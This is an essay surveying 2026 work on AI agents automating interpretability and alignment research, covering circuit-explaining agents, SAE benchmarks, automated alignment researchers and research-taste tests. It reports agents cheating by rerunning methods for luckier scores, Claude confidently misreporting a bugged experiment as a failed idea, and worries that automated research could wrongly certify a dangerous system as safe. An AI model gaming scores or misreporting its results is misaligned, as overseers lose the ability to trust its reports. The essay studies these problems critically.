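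Other researchers automated the search for circuits. One method, ACDC, tests a network's connections by removing them, and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, which is faster. Both methods are used to find a small set of connections that preserves a behaviour, but people still have to explain what the parts do. Both also start from a fixed division of the network into parts, just as the description method starts from single neurons.

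By 2026, agents were choosing their own experiments. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers whose circuits were known because other researchers had trained each network to follow a short program. One network computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so for "x a x" it should output 1, 1/2 and 2/3. One part of the network marks each "x" and another averages the marks. The agent receives the circuit and some examples, looks at a part's activations, proposes what the part does, and writes code to test the proposal. If the test fails, the agent proposes something else.

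The best agents picked the right role out of five for 79% of the parts and described the whole task correctly for 83% of the networks. The stronger models' hypotheses usually fitted what they had observed. More of the failures came from incomplete test plans, unresolved hypotheses, and code that crashed. GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded 52% of the time, against 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better models will probably avoid the crashes.

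Letting an agent choose its experiments doesn't necessarily improve its explanations. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with the same model interpreting a fixed set of results in a single pass. On six tasks with published circuits, the agent made about 14 tool calls for each part of a circuit but did no better overall. They also found that the model could list the parts of the best-known circuit from memory. The score measured agreement with published explanations, so an agent would have scored higher by repeating the doubtful label for the previous-token head.

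*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a concept, such as cats or Portuguese, and asks them to find the entry that best represents it in an SAE dictionary of 131,072 entries. It scores how prominently the chosen entry fires, how well it separates texts about the concept from similar texts, and how well it steers the model. Entries chosen by human experts scored 85.6 overall.

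| Model running the agent | Texts written per task | Entries tested per task | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 39 | 32 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78 | 80 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51 | 14 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83 | 67 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 115 | 20 | 57.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 33 | 40 | 52.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three times as many texts as Kimi K3 but scored lower. Tan and colleagues attribute success to good counterexamples and careful reading of results. Claude Opus 5, for example, found an entry that fired on sentences about cats, tried it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rejected it when it fired on those too. But when looking for an entry for Portuguese, the same model ran the right test, comparing a Portuguese text with its English translation, and then submitted the entry even though it had fired more strongly on the English (4.50) than on the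 Portuguese (3.81).

Every run in this benchmark ends with the agent submitting one dictionary entry, so no number of runs could give the answer that the concept has no single entry. That is a real possibility, given how SAE features split and absorb one another.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to automating a whole study. People set the objective and the evaluation criteria, and agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, check them and revise. In one study of belief, the system told a model that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey, then asked either where the final is or where James thinks it is. Setting one attention head in Pythia-1B to zero cut accuracy about James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34. Setting three other heads to zero cut accuracy about the real location from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy about James's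 belief to 1.00.

Wang and colleagues call these "belief heads". The numbers would also fit a simpler account in which one head copies the place named in the prompt and the other three oppose copying. Prompts that mention Los Angeles without saying that anyone believes anything would help to distinguish the two accounts. The system did help decide what counted as an answer, since it devised the kinds of question to ask. But the study's definition of belief covers both a model's internal representation of a proposition as true and its expressed acceptance of it. A model that states something it represents as false has the second without the first, and this is the case people worry about most.

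### Ten failures with a score

Agents have done best where people chose the measure of success beforehand. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. This is broader alignment research rather than interpretability, but it shows what running many experiments can achieve.

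Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and shared their results. On each benchmark the score was

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents maximised the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of the benchmarks.

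The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

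The conditions favored the agents. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 2 points, the best score will be about 5 points too high. Some agents exploited this randomness. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method to try for a luckier score. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that people build the benchmarks and refine the promising methods that agents find.

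The conceptual work went into building the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues define deception as "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured". Whoever builds a test for this has to decide what it means for a model to know something privately. The agents could then reduce the measured failure without considering that question. Methods optimised on a single benchmark did not generalise, so the range of tests mattered as well as the number of attempts.

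### Choosing between proposals

Agents that choose questions as well as answer them need some judgement about which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then rescored the proposals.

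The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Some models that do very well on agentic tasks, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were near chance. Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, random guessing could easily produce a score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so small differences between models mean little. But there is no sign of the rapid improvement that models have shown at running experiments.

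Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers held confidently after discussion, and to 77% when they also required a clear difference in score. The benchmark therefore contains the cases on which experts were most likely to agree. It records the experts' preferences rather than the projects' outcomes. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

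### What more runs could buy

Many delays in this field happened because nobody had run checks that were already possible, such as running the same ablations on both measures of in-context learning. Agents could routinely compare results under every common definition of a term. If they repeated the audit of neurons in Qwen3-32B with twenty thresholds for weak firing and several rules for what counts as "one thing", readers would see how the disputed 90% figure changes with the definition. They could then accept any conclusion that held across the whole range without first agreeing on a definition.

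Controls would become routine too. With 999 random networks instead of the 20 that Méloux and colleagues used, the lowest possible p-value would fall from about 0.048 to 0.001. Before anyone publishes a result from a new method, an agent could also test the method on a network whose workings are already known. These runs would still need computing power, but they would no longer take a week of a researcher's time.

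Agents can also recheck old evidence, which people seldom have time or incentive to do. Such rechecking revealed the doubtful previous-token head, and Cammarata's team used agents to retrace the car-and-dog circuit. Agents also read more widely than most specialists. David Chanin, who earlier described absorption in SAEs, had Claude work overnight on improving them. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) describes how Claude found a 2010 paper on dictionary learning that Chanin had never heard of and turned its algorithm into a better encoder.

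Agents don't need good taste in questions for any of this. Tests that are easy to run give people more surprising results to think about, and several of the field's better concepts began with such a result. The new labels for the Othello board followed a puzzling result from probes, and the concept of approximate cosets came from data that fit a hypothesis poorly.

### A search needs a score

Chanin's experiment worked so well because he used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He could therefore measure how accurately SAE entries fired when the corresponding features were present. Claude raised this score from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning and to 0.97 within another day. But Chanin could not show that the improvements carried over to language models. Nobody knows the true features of those models, so researchers have to rely on indirect scores, and testing one change properly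 can cost more than $1,000.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined those indirect scores. At some settings, two of them got worse the longer an SAE trained, so an agent told to maximise either one could learn to prefer an untrained SAE. On several measures, each of three random seeds produced a different winner among four similar designs. Running more agents against such a score would produce more winners and more unwarranted confidence in them.

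A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) gives agents the task of improving SAEs, mainly by getting a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Agents could repeat in a week what DeepMind's team did on that trade-off in 2024 and still leave open whether SAEs recover a model's own units. AI's successes in mathematics in 2026 had the same limit, since they were on questions that mathematicians had already stated precisely.

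Haklay and colleagues propose a way to score groupings of attention heads without using human concepts. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, human experts' groupings for the two-name task scored 0.21, random groupings −0.28, and the agent's groupings 0.03 on average. The test needs no published labels, so an agent can't improve its score by memorising them. But it treats heads as doing the same job only if they are interchangeable, so two heads that both copy names but read them from different directions in the residual stream would fail. A person still has to decide whether that difference matters.

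Agents are also less independent than their number suggests. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. One reason is that agents share weights, training data and methods, so their errors tend to coincide. Agreement among a hundred agents may therefore be little stronger evidence than the opinion of one. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy belonged to one family.

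Shared tools cause the same problem. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have several unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that the next word was "boat", but the automated tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Applying that tool to a million neurons would have made polysemanticity look extremely well established.

People then have to read what the agents produce. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output. Researchers who looked through them often came away with wrong impressions. In Chanin's project, a bug kept one experiment from testing anything, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. Chanin caught the mistake because he was following a single agent.

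### Can testable work help with arguments?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it: work that aims to raise a number; "normal science", in which people test hypotheses by experiment or proof; and conceptual research, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Interpretability experiments are normal science on this scheme, while arguments about what a feature *is* are conceptual until somebody finds a testable consequence.

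Carlsmith is much more optimistic about automating empirical work than conceptual work, because experiments expose mistakes, whereas philosophical disagreements can last indefinitely. But he thinks a lot of automated empirical work would also help with conceptual work, by testing ways of judging arguments. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Or two AIs could debate a question with a known answer before a judge who doesn't know it. Researchers would then have some reason to trust the methods that work in these tests on questions without known answers. He doesn't expect this to make conceptual research unnecessary.

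One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science itself depends on conceptual work, so experimental feedback alone won't produce a good scientist. Carlsmith's categories allow for this, since they concern how people evaluate research, not what kind of thinking goes into it. But the objection still matters here, because a scientist doing ordinary experiments sometimes has to ask whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to, and for years nobody asked this about the loss at token 500.

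None of the benchmarks above rewards an agent for asking that question, but one could. Networks trained on Othello turned out not to represent the board in terms of "black" and "white". Researchers could train networks on new games, describe the boards to agents in terms those networks don't use either, and withhold the better description. They could then count how often agents replace the terms they were given instead of building a larger probe, and whether a thousand agents do so more often than ten.
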